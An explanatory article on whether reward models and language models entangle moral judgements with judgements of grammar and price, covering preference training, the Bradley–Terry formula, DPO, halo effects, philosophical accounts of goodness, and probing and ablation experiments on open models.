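# Entanglement of moral and non-moral judgements in reward models and preference-based alignment

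## Moral and non-moral judgement, and how models are trained on preferences

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually train them partly on preferences. A person or another model compares responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses of the preferred sort. A response may be judged better because it is kinder or declines to help with a crime, or because it is more accurate, better written or more to the point. These are different kinds of goodness, but the training data usually don't distinguish them. Researchers have begun to measure whether models nevertheless do.

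Moral judgements of an act can differ from grammatical judgements of the sentence describing it. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had one group of people rate sentences for morality and another rate them for grammar, both on scales from −10 to +10. "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" averaged 8.21 for grammar and −8.14 for morality, while "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" averaged −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality. The raters had no evident difficulty separating the two judgements.

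A moral judgement is a rating of how right or wrong, virtuous or harmful an action or response is. A non-moral judgement is a rating of some other kind of goodness, such as grammar, style, argument quality or price. Cho and colleagues call it value entanglement when a model's moral and non-moral judgements are more closely linked than people's ratings, or the facts, warrant.

### Training on preferences, step by step

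Preference-based fine-tuning further trains a language model on comparisons that record which of two responses is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the classic description in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used the method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

About 40 contractors first wrote example responses for the model to imitate. The model then produced between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was an efficient way to collect comparisons.

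Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They removed the final layer of a language model and made the model output a score instead of predicting the next word. They then trained it until the response the contractor had ranked higher tended to get the higher score.

In the last step, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because a model that optimises a learned score too hard can produce text that scores well without being good. The prompts for this step had no human labels, so the contractors' preferences could affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

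The contractors' criteria were mixed by design. They had to infer what the user wanted, but also consider truthfulness and potentially harmful output such as biased or toxic language. These aims can conflict, as when a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair of responses could get opposite verdicts in the two phases. Even with detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

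The evaluation forms did separate some of these matters. They included an overall quality rating from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no items for made-up facts, failure to follow the instruction, harmful advice, denigration of a protected class and several others. One item, "Expresses moral judgment", recorded whether a response moralises, not whether it is morally good. But the reward model's training objective includes none of these items, only the prompt, the two responses and the contractor's ranking of them.

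### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already worked out in 1929 for chess. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his own interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale but people can still tell which of two samples they like more. Each item gets a positive "worth", and the probability of choosing an item from a pair is its share of the pair's total worth. If $r$ is the logarithm of worth, this becomes

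$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving 0.5.

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the person chose A and about 1.70 if they chose B, in which case training adjusts the scores more.

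Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, since only the difference counts. A reward score therefore means nothing on its own, and the size of a gap between scores depends on each model's scale. For this reason, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compares reward models by which response in a pair each one ranks higher and ignores the size of the gap.

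In this formula, $r$ is a single number whatever the reasons for the choice. Suppose a manager wants help with a letter of dismissal. Response A is courteous and clear, and response B is contemptuous and muddled. One contractor picks A because contempt towards someone losing a job is wrong, and another picks A because B is hard to follow. The first judgement is moral and the second is non-moral, but the contractors' records are identical, so the reward model is trained to raise A's score relative to B's in both cases.

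A single score can hide disagreement between judges, as an example from Bradley's own field shows. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, comparing each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons and each of the others in seven of ten. The second judge chose the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. Pooled, the counts were 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, which looks like near-indifference. Bradley attributes the large overall effect to disagreement between the judges. He adds, from long experience with food and consumer tests, that the model usually fits well. When it doesn't, he says, one item often has a characteristic the others lack, which may sway the choice whenever that item comes up. Bradley was writing about food, but a morally shocking response among ordinary ones could plausibly be such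 an item.

Bradley's chapter extends the method beyond a single number, to judgements on several attributes for each pair. In practice, though, a single number is the norm. Leshinskaya and Chakroff, in *Value as Semantic Embedding*, describe value in modern AI agents as a scalar magnitude that represents how desirable a state or action is.

A reward model need not conflate different kinds of goodness just because it combines them in a single score. A network could in principle assess the morality of a response and the quality of its prose separately, and combine the two only in the last step. But the single score makes conflation possible, and training does not correct it because the objective has no term that rewards keeping the two apart. Researchers can find out whether it occurs only by examining ratings and the network's internal computations.

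### Leaving out the reward model, or the human

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the language model on the comparisons directly. They started from the same objective as before, high reward with a penalty for drifting, and solved it for the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

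$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The leftover term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a formula in probabilities that the language model can compute itself.

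Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The difference in implicit reward is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.53 for the choice the human made. Further training pushes that figure up. The method removes a stage and its reinforcement learning. It still scores each response with a single number, now implicit in the language model's probabilities, so moral and stylistic reasons for a choice still can't be distinguished in the data.

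In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person, typically using a rubric written by people. Rafailov and colleagues mention safety and harmlessness as attributes for which developers have produced preference data this way. A model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a human rater. Unlike a reward model, it works from instructions, so one can ask it to rate a text's morality and then its grammar, while an ordinary reward model has a single output for both.

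Language models can be surprisingly good at labelling moral claims. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four models label everyday moral claims as true or false without human labels to learn from. The procedure searches for a consistent set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. On a sample of 2,024 claims, the labels matched human labels at least 81% of the time, and for three of the four models, fine-tuning on them worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. The models judged single claims rather than choosing between two responses, and the study tested whether their moral verdicts were right, not whether moral content would distort their judgement of something else. If moral content did have that effect, a model used as a judge would presumably pass the distortion on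 to every model trained on its choices.

### Ratings, correlations and directions

Most of the evidence on entanglement consists of ratings. People or models rate each item on a fixed numerical scale, and researchers average the ratings over raters or repeated runs. Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$ (not the reward, which uses the same letter), is the standard measure of whether two sets of ratings vary together. To calculate it, researchers subtract the average first rating from each item's first rating, do the same for the second rating, and multiply the two differences. They then add up the products and scale the sum to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the two ratings rise together along a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

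Four sentences from Cho and colleagues, with their average human ratings, make a small example.

| Sentence | Morality | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 9.05 | 8.88 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | 8.66 | −7.00 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | −8.14 | 8.21 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −9.20 | −7.45 |

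The correlation between the two columns is about 0.08, and Cho and colleagues report 0.05 across the whole set of 68 sentences. If a rater took six points off the third sentence's grammar score because its content is repellent, but otherwise agreed with the table, the correlation would rise to about 0.30. Entanglement produces this kind of increase, which is detectable only because the set contains good acts in bad grammar and bad acts in good grammar. If all the generous acts were described in grammatical sentences and all the cruel ones in ungrammatical sentences, even a perfectly fair rater would show a correlation near 1.

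A correlation does not measure the size of a bias in points, because the coefficient would be the same if a rater compressed every rating into half the scale. It does not show which judgement is affecting the other either, so researchers also compare each set of ratings with an outside standard, such as human ratings or retail prices.

Researchers can examine what happens inside a model as well as the ratings it outputs. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some attributes correspond roughly to directions in this space. Cho and colleagues find a direction for morality by averaging the activations for sentences about virtuous acts and subtracting the average for sentences about harmful ones. They then use an inner product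 to compute how far a new sentence lies along that direction, which serves as an internal score for morality. The same method yields a direction for grammar.

To compare two directions one can use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Here $u \cdot v$ is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and the bars stand for length. The cosine for the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, so they are at right angles.

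The cosine similarity between two directions is a different measure from the correlation between two internal scores, which is what Cho and colleagues report. Suppose a space has two dimensions, with one direction along each axis, and three sentences have activations (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, yet the sentences' scores along them are perfectly correlated. This can happen because cosine similarity depends only on the directions, while the correlation also depends on where the model places the particular sentences.

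### Three questions

The general worry about mixed preferences can be split into three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the judgements are entangled, meaning that a model's ratings of grammar or price, or the corresponding scores inside it, follow moral content more closely than human ratings or real prices do. The second is whether moral training carries over, so that rewarding a model for morally good responses changes how it judges form or quality. Answering this causal question requires comparing the same model before and after training on moral preferences alone. No published study appears to have made that comparison for judgements of form, so the evidence comes from related experiments. The third is whether model ratings can replace human ones. A model may match people closely on morality and still be a poor substitute on grammar or price if its ratings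 there partly reflect moral judgement.

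## What counts as entanglement

Value entanglement is an excess of correlation. A model rates a set of items for two kinds of value, say morality and grammar. Researchers then compare the correlation between its two ratings with the correlation in some standard, such as human ratings of the same items:

$$\text{excess} = r(\text{model morality}, \text{model grammar}) - r(\text{standard morality}, \text{standard grammar})$$

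The two values must vary independently across the items, so that the second term, the correlation in people's ratings, is close to zero. If a model's ratings correlate at 0.40 and people's at 0.05, the excess is 0.35. A clearly negative correlation would also count as entanglement, because grammar ratings that rise with immorality also depend on moral content.

The number of items matters because unrelated ratings can correlate by chance. With 68 independent items, two such ratings will correlate beyond ±0.24 about one time in twenty. The 68 sentences in the grammar set of Cho and colleagues are not fully independent, since they describe 17 actions in four versions each, with more errors in each successive version. This design makes the set orthogonal, but it also means that the moral comparison rests on 17 actions. If the descriptions of the wicked actions happened to be clumsier, they might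 get lower grammar ratings even if the wickedness itself had no effect. The human ratings partly guard against this, because clumsy phrasing should have lowered people's ratings too.

Random noise in a model's ratings makes entanglement look weaker than it is. If half the variance in the model's grammar ratings is noise, a true correlation of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.28. A model that assigned grammar scores at random would show no entanglement, so a low correlation does not mean that a model judges grammar well.

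The result also depends on the standard the ratings are compared with. Cho and colleagues use human ratings for grammar but retail prices for economic value. Their second set of sentences places an object in the background of the same 17 actions. For instance, while the narrator donates a kidney, the nurse wears a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko or a $7,500 Omega. The price of the watch has nothing to do with the donation, so ratings of economic value that vary with the action deviate from the retail prices, regardless of how people would have rated the same sentences.

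### Ratings, representations and training data

Entanglement can occur in a model's internal representations as well as in its ratings. Leshinskaya and Chakroff used the word in this sense in 2023. They extracted moral value and hedonic value (how pleasant something is for oneself) from embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text) produced by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They could separate both values from an unrelated control attribute, but not from each other. "Winning the lottery" scored high on moral value and "losing my wallet" scored low, although neither is a moral achievement or failing.

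Entanglement in a model's representations does not guarantee entanglement in its ratings, or vice versa. Later computations might correct for overlapping representations so that the model still answers sensibly, and a model with separate representations could give entangled ratings if it combines them before it answers.

The corresponding problem in training data is confounding. If the preferred responses are usually both kinder and better written, it is unclear which quality explains the choices. Confounding can arise without anyone making a mistake, and it is a possible cause of entanglement in a model, not an instance of it. Cho and colleagues suspect an earlier cause, the ordinary text from which models first learn. People use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences, so a model that learns from patterns of words may come to represent all three similarly.

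### Other reasons why two ratings rise together

Two ratings can correlate without either influencing the other. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player who likes hearty men and finds brawn handsome, and a drama student who likes witty men and finds a lean, ascetic look handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likability and looks will correlate because the men's traits do. Similarly, if fraudsters tend to write badly, a model that gives scam emails low grammar ratings may be right. An orthogonal stimulus set, in which moral content and grammar are uncorrelated, removes this possibility.

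A model might still apply a real correlation where it doesn't hold. For example, if it has learned that scams tend to be badly written, it might give a well-written scam a low score for grammar. That would be an error, since the sentences themselves contain all the evidence about their grammar.

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one trait, on ratings of a separate trait. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, people who like someone guess favourably about traits they know little about. In the strong version, their liking changes how they rate traits they can observe perfectly well. Only the strong version could apply to grammar, which a model can observe in the sentence, but a model may have to guess prices. The economic set of Cho and colleagues includes a $179 clock, the Newgate Mr Edwards, and a model with no information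 about that clock might base its rating on the rest of the sentence. Its ratings would be entangled by the definition, but partly because it lacked information about the clock.

Entanglement is a pattern in ratings or representations, and a halo effect is only one possible cause of it.

One possible explanation for the correlation between moral and grammar ratings is that models give low ratings to unfamiliar text. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in training text, and descriptions of atrocities may be too. Cho and colleagues tested this explanation using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46. Perplexity correlated at −0.589 with the grammar ratings but only at −0.149 with the moral ratings.

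They then calculated a partial correlation, which is what remains of the link between moral and grammar ratings after removing what each shares with perplexity. The paper prints the result as 0.0491 with p < 0.001, which cannot be right for 68 sentences. One can check it against the other figures. With $m$ for morality, $g$ for grammar and $p$ for perplexity, the standard formula gives

$$r_{mg \cdot p} = \frac{r_{mg} - r_{mp}\,r_{gp}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mp}^2)(1 - r_{gp}^2)}} = \frac{0.46 - (-0.149)(-0.589)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.149^2)(1 - 0.589^2)}} \approx 0.47$$

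Cho and colleagues used the logarithm of perplexity, so the match need not be exact, but they probably meant 0.491. They also selected new versions of the sentences so that those with many errors had about the same perplexity as those with few, and the correlation was still 0.40. Rarity is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for this model. Some good deeds in the set, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are also rare.

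### Whether goodness comes in kinds

The test assumes that a good deed and a good sentence are good in different ways. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), defended a strong version of this idea by comparing "good" with "red". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car. "Good" is like "big" in this way, since a big flea is not a big animal. What "good" requires depends on the noun, and Geach concludes that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so.

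Geach denies that "good" is ambiguous, even though its standard depends on the noun it modifies. Similarly, "the square of" has one meaning, even though there is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. The result is definite once the number is given, just as the standard for "good" is definite once the noun is given. A rater who gives a low grammar score to a well-formed sentence about selling fake medicine has applied the standard for acts to a question about sentences. In a similar case, Geach notes that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act.

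Anderson (1993) argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that people need many standards because they value things in many ways. People find a dessert delectable, a speech boring or a person honourable, and what merits delight does not generally merit respect. Reducing the standards to one would leave people with "a monolithic 'pro' or 'con' attitude". She is writing about how people understand themselves, but the phrase would also suit a reward model's single score.

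Some philosophers disagree. G. E. Moore held that all good things share one simple property, goodness, in different amounts. *Is anything just plain good?* (2015) describes a common objection to Geach, that his examples show how people ordinarily use "good" but don't show that the word makes no sense without a noun. The test for entanglement doesn't require settling this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), almost everyone, Moore included, accepts that many different things have value. For example, someone who thinks that grammar matters only because it adds to human happiness can still count the errors in a sentence.

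Thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", describe and evaluate at the same time, and they are a harder problem. Bernard Williams popularised the term in the 1980s, and Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue against a sharp division between facts and values. In Putnam's example, a parent who calls a child's teacher very cruel describes the teacher's behaviour and criticises him both as a person and as a teacher. The moral fault is also a fault in him as a teacher, so a correlation between moral and quality ratings would not be a mistake in such a case.

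Judgements about grammar and price are clearly non-moral. One can explain what is wrong with "I donating me kidney" without any moral vocabulary, and a new Casio costs $25 regardless of who wears it. Many qualities that matter in a chatbot's responses are harder to classify, because words like "preachy", "evasive" and "sincere" describe a way of writing but also imply some moral judgement.

### A joke, an essay and a harmful answer

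Anderson describes a person who laughs at a racist joke and is then embarrassed. On her account, the embarrassment reflects a judgement that the joke did not merit laughter and so was not really funny, which means that its moral fault makes it a worse joke. One could reply, as with Geach's chess move, that a good joke need not be a good thing to tell, and that the person is embarrassed because the joke was funny. Both views are reasonable, so a low funniness rating for a cruel but well-told joke isn't evidence of entanglement, whereas a low timing rating would be, because both sides agree that the joke was told well.

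Whether manipulation makes a fluent essay worse as an essay depends on what the essay is for. Geach says that people who don't know the purpose of a hygrometer don't know what "good hygrometer" means, and essays are similar. If an essay is meant to give readers reasons for a conclusion, hiding the evidence on the other side is dishonest and also weakens the argument, so a rater can fairly take points off for argument quality. In advertising copy, the same omission may make the text more effective. Some manipulation doesn't affect the argument. A sound case for wearing seat belts is still sound if the writer adds needlessly frightening stories. The sentences can be equally fluent in all these cases.

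Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account, and a model gives correct instructions in a sensible order. The answer is clear and accurate, so a rater who scored it low on clarity would be making the same mistake as one who marked down the grammar of a well-formed sentence about a crime. Geach points out that one can call someone a good burglar without commending him. Likewise, the instructions are a good answer to the question even though they are a bad response from an assistant that is supposed to avoid helping with crimes. An overall preference score that is meant to cover safety should be lower because of this moral fault. Only ratings of narrower qualities, such as clarity, can show whether the fault has affected judgements it shouldn't.

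### People as a standard

Human ratings are themselves subject to halo effects. Thorndike (1920), who named the effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, studied army officers' ratings of other men and found the correlations between qualities "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge of 137 aviation cadets, whose ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Some of this correlation could be real, but one would expect intelligence to be much more closely related to leadership than to physique.

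To test the effect, Nisbett and Wilson filmed a Belgian lecturer with a noticeable French accent answering the same questions about teaching in two ways. In one interview he was warm and respectful towards students, and in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one of the interviews and rated him on eight-point scales. On average, they rated their liking for him at 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Opinion on his accent was evenly divided after the warm interview, but the great majority found it irritating after the cold one.

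The lecturer might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two films. The silent films could not show whether he had softened his accent for the warm part. The students also misjudged what had influenced their ratings. Most of those asked denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Students who had seen the cold interview tended to believe the opposite, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

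Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to the rating of texts. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. By contrast, moral content hardly affected the average grammar ratings that Cho and colleagues collected. Human ratings can evidently be biased for one quality but not for another.

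Moral judgement can also affect answers to questions that seem purely factual. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit. In one version he knows the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other he knows it will help. In both versions he says he doesn't care. Of those who read about harm, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he did *not* help it intentionally.

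A second experiment, with 42 people, described a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do this intentionally. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, people assigned an average of 4.8 points of blame for the bad side effects and 1.4 points of praise for the good ones.

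According to the review *The Knobe Effect*, researchers have replicated the pattern across different stories, cultures and ages, but they disagree about its explanation. In a later reply, Knobe notes that his critics Adams and Steadman accept the finding about how people use the word "intentionally". The dispute is over whether this usage reveals anything about the concept of intentional action. If the ordinary concept is partly moral, people are applying it correctly; otherwise, many are making a mistake. A language model that called the harm intentional 82% of the time and the help 23% of the time would match people exactly, but that would not show whether its answers were right.

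Being more entangled than humans is therefore different from being wrongly entangled. A model that marked down the cold lecturer's appearance as much as the students did would be wrongly entangled, though no more entangled than they were. If cruelty lowered a model's ratings of jokes more than it lowers people's, the model would be more entangled than people, but it might also judge jokes better if Anderson is right about them.

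Cho and colleagues' two tests provide different evidence about these claims. In the grammar test, they can compare a model's judgements with people's and with the number of errors in each sentence, which doesn't depend on opinion. In the price test, they compare the model's estimates only with retail prices, although their abstract describes both results as relative to human norms. They did not ask people to estimate the price of a watch in a sentence about a crime. A model that estimates a lower price for the watch because of the crime is wrong, but people might make the same mistake.

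## How moral and non-moral value overlap inside the model

If a model gives a well-formed sentence a lower grammar rating because it describes a crime, moral content must affect the grammar judgement somewhere inside the model. Cho and colleagues looked for this effect in models whose internals anyone can inspect, mainly Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. They measured moral, grammatical and economic value in each layer, then altered the moral part and checked whether the ratings changed.

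### Finding a direction

To find the attribute direction for morality, they used 48 pairs of sentences, each with a virtuous act and a harmful one. They recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each sentence, by which point the model has processed all of it. In each layer, the direction is the virtuous average minus the harmful one, divided by its length:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{good}} - \bar{x}_{\text{bad}}}{\|\bar{x}_{\text{good}} - \bar{x}_{\text{bad}}\|}$$

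The score of a new sentence with activations $x$ is then the inner product $d \cdot x$, its projection onto the direction.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with virtuous sentences averaging (2, 1) and harmful ones (−2, 1). The difference is (4, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives a moral direction of (1, 0). If grammatical sentences average (3, 4) and ungrammatical ones (0, 0), the same calculation gives a grammar direction of (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6, so moving a sentence's activation one unit along the moral direction adds 0.6 to its grammar score, even if its grammar stays the same.

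The method works best when the two sides of a pair differ only in the attribute of interest. The grammar pairs come close, for example "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". In the moral pairs, the harmful acts are also larger in scale, more technological and less plausible, so the moral direction may partly encode those differences. One virtuous narrator smuggles clean water into a war-torn city on foot, while the harmful ones detonate a nuclear device in the Mariana Trench or release a swarm of nanobots. The price examples contrast a Gulfstream jet and a thoroughbred racehorse with a paper airplane and a rocking horse, so the price direction could partly separate real things from toys.

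The appendix also mislabels the grammar examples, printing the ungrammatical ones under "positive" and the grammatical ones under "negative". If the calculation had used those labels, grammar scores would rise with the number of errors, and their correlations with moral scores would have the wrong sign. The main text gives the examples in the right order, so this is probably only a printing error.

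To validate the directions, Cho and colleagues projected other items onto them, including moral scenarios that people had already rated and objects shown without a moral context, and compared the scores with the known ratings or prices. This check can show that a direction tracks an attribute, but not that the model uses the direction when it answers, so they also needed to intervene in the model.

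### Scores from layer to layer

In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammar scores of the 68 test sentences correlated most strongly at layer 21 of 28, with a coefficient of 0.75. The act described in a sentence affected both scores, but the number of errors had a detectable effect only on the grammar score.

The size of this effect at layer 21 can be estimated with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the scores among possible influences. The appendix has two tables for this layer, and their figures differ. The morality of the act accounts for about three times as much of the variation in grammar scores as the number of errors does in one table, and about 1.4 times as much in the other. Layer 21 is the most extreme case. At layer 6, errors affected the grammar score and morality had no detectable effect, while at layer 19 both mattered but errors mattered more.

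The conflict between the tables is more serious for Gemma-2 9B. At layer 20, one table shows that errors strongly affect the grammar score, and the other shows no effect. If the second table is right, the grammar direction doesn't measure grammar at that layer, and its link with morality is no evidence that the model conflates the two. The same conflict occurs for Mistral-Small 24B at layer 17.

Overlap inside a model may not show up in its answers. In the newer Qwen3 32B, morality still affected the grammar score at layer 28, though it explained only about a tenth as much of the variation as errors did. But the grammar ratings the model gave had a correlation of only 0.04 with human moral ratings.

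Moral and economic (price) scores correlated positively in early layers, at 0.37 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.25 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral-Small 24B. The correlation turned negative in the middle layers, reaching −0.80 at layer 17 of Qwen2.5 7B, −0.47 in Gemma-2 9B and −0.56 in Mistral-Small 24B. The early result for Gemma-2 9B comes from the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words into a description of an act, so it may be weak evidence about morality.

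A correlation of −0.80 seems to mean that the moral and economic directions are nearly opposite, but they need not be. The test sentences describe acts that range from saving a child to planning a massacre, while the price differences come from a watch or a coat in the background. Suppose the moral scores have a standard deviation of 10, the two directions have a cosine of only −0.1, and the object's price contributes an independent signal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Morality then contributes a standard deviation of 1 to the economic score, and the correlation is

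$$\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx -0.89$$

A slight overlap between moral and economic value is enough for morality to affect the economic score more than price does, if the model represents price only weakly. There is some evidence of this at layer 9 of Qwen2.5 7B, where the price level had no statistically significant effect on the economic score but morality had a large one.

The negative correlation also conflicts with the model's behaviour, since Qwen2.5 7B gives objects higher price ratings in sentences about good deeds. Evidently the economic direction at layer 17 doesn't determine the price rating by itself.

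### Embedding models

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as OpenAI's, so Cho and colleagues used embedding models from OpenAI and Google as the nearest substitute. An embedding model returns one vector for a whole text, and developers build it to place texts with similar meanings close together. Here the researchers derived the directions from phrases instead of sentences. For morality, they took the average vector for phrases such as "ethical" and "morally upstanding" and subtracted the average for phrases such as "unethical" and "truly nefarious". For grammar, they contrasted phrases such as "well written" and "syntactically well-formed" with their opposites.

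In OpenAI's embeddings, the moral and grammar vectors correlated at 0.58. Each correlated at only 0.04 with a control attribute, how much physical movement something involves, so not every pair of attributes overlaps this much. Across the 68 sentences, the moral and grammar scores correlated at 0.80. The table shows how each score correlated with human ratings of the same sentences.

| Score | Human morality ratings | Human grammar ratings |
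|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moral | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI, grammar | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Google, moral | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Google, grammar | 0.59 | −0.09 |

Cho and colleagues see here a stronger form of the conflation they see in the ratings. But the grammar scores barely track grammar. An embedding that captures what a text is about may discard most information about its grammar, and a direction built from words of praise and blame would then pick up little except general approval. That would still be a problem for anyone using such a score to measure grammar, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents grammar and confuses it with morality.

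Moral and economic scores were nearly unrelated in OpenAI's embeddings but correlated at 0.62 in Google's. However, Google's economic scores correlated only weakly with actual prices, at −0.13. Leshinskaya and Chakroff had already found overlap between moral value and pleasantness in embeddings in 2023.

### Removing or flipping the moral direction

Directional ablation tests whether a model uses a direction. While the model works on its answer, the researchers change the part of its activations that lies along the direction:

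$$x' = x - a\,d\,(d \cdot x)$$

Here $d$ is the unit vector for the attribute and $a$ sets the strength of the change. With $a = 1$, the formula removes the activations' component along $d$, so the score along $d$ becomes 0. With $a = 2$, it reverses the score's sign and keeps the activation vector's length the same. Cho and colleagues applied the formula to one layer at a time, at every token, using the direction they had found for that layer.

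They first validated the method on 464 moral scenarios with existing human ratings. If the direction matters for moral judgement, interfering with it should make the model's moral ratings worse. Doing so in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation with the human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. As a control, they had the model rate the size of 32 animals, and they counted an effect as significant only if it exceeded the change on this task. They relied mainly on double ablation, with $a = 2$, because they found its effects more consistent and selective.

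Double ablation of the moral direction in the middle layers brought Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings closer to people's. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 in the best layer, compared with 0.78 for objects presented without a moral context. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B showed a similar pattern.

Ablating the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse, as expected, but in some layers it made moral ratings better. Ablating the economic direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the low starting correlation, which had little room to fall.

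The improvements suggest that moral information had been interfering with the other judgements, though a worked example shows that this interference can't fully explain them when $a = 2$. With the moral direction (1, 0) and the grammar direction (0.6, 0.8) from before, a well-formed sentence about a crime with activations (−3, 2) has a grammar score of 0.6 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = −0.2.

| | Activations | Moral score | Grammar score |
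|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | (−3, 2) | −3 | −0.2 |
| $a = 1$ | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| $a = 2$ | (3, 2) | 3 | 3.4 |

The score of 3.4 looks best only because the example has a single sentence. A sentence about a good deed in equally good grammar would start at (3, 2), with a grammar score of 3.4, and $a = 2$ would lower that score to −0.2. The two sentences would swap scores, giving the sentence about the crime the unfair advantage that the other had before. With $a = 1$, both score 1.6, as they should, since their grammar is equally good.

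If we add ungrammatical versions of both sentences, at (3, −2) and (−3, −2), the grammar score's correlation with true grammar is about 0.66 before ablation, 1 with $a = 1$, and 0.66 again with $a = 2$. In general, if moral content and grammar vary independently and the grammar score is a weighted sum of the two, flipping the moral part can't improve this correlation. This follows from the formula, and Cho and colleagues don't report it. The improvement they found with $a = 2$ therefore needs a further explanation.

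The identified direction probably carries only part of the moral information. If it carried all of it, removing the direction should have reduced the correlation with human moral ratings to about 0, and flipping it should have made the correlation strongly negative. Instead, the correlation was still 0.68. Later layers still receive the rest of each activation vector, from which they can presumably recover the information that selling fake medicine is wrong.

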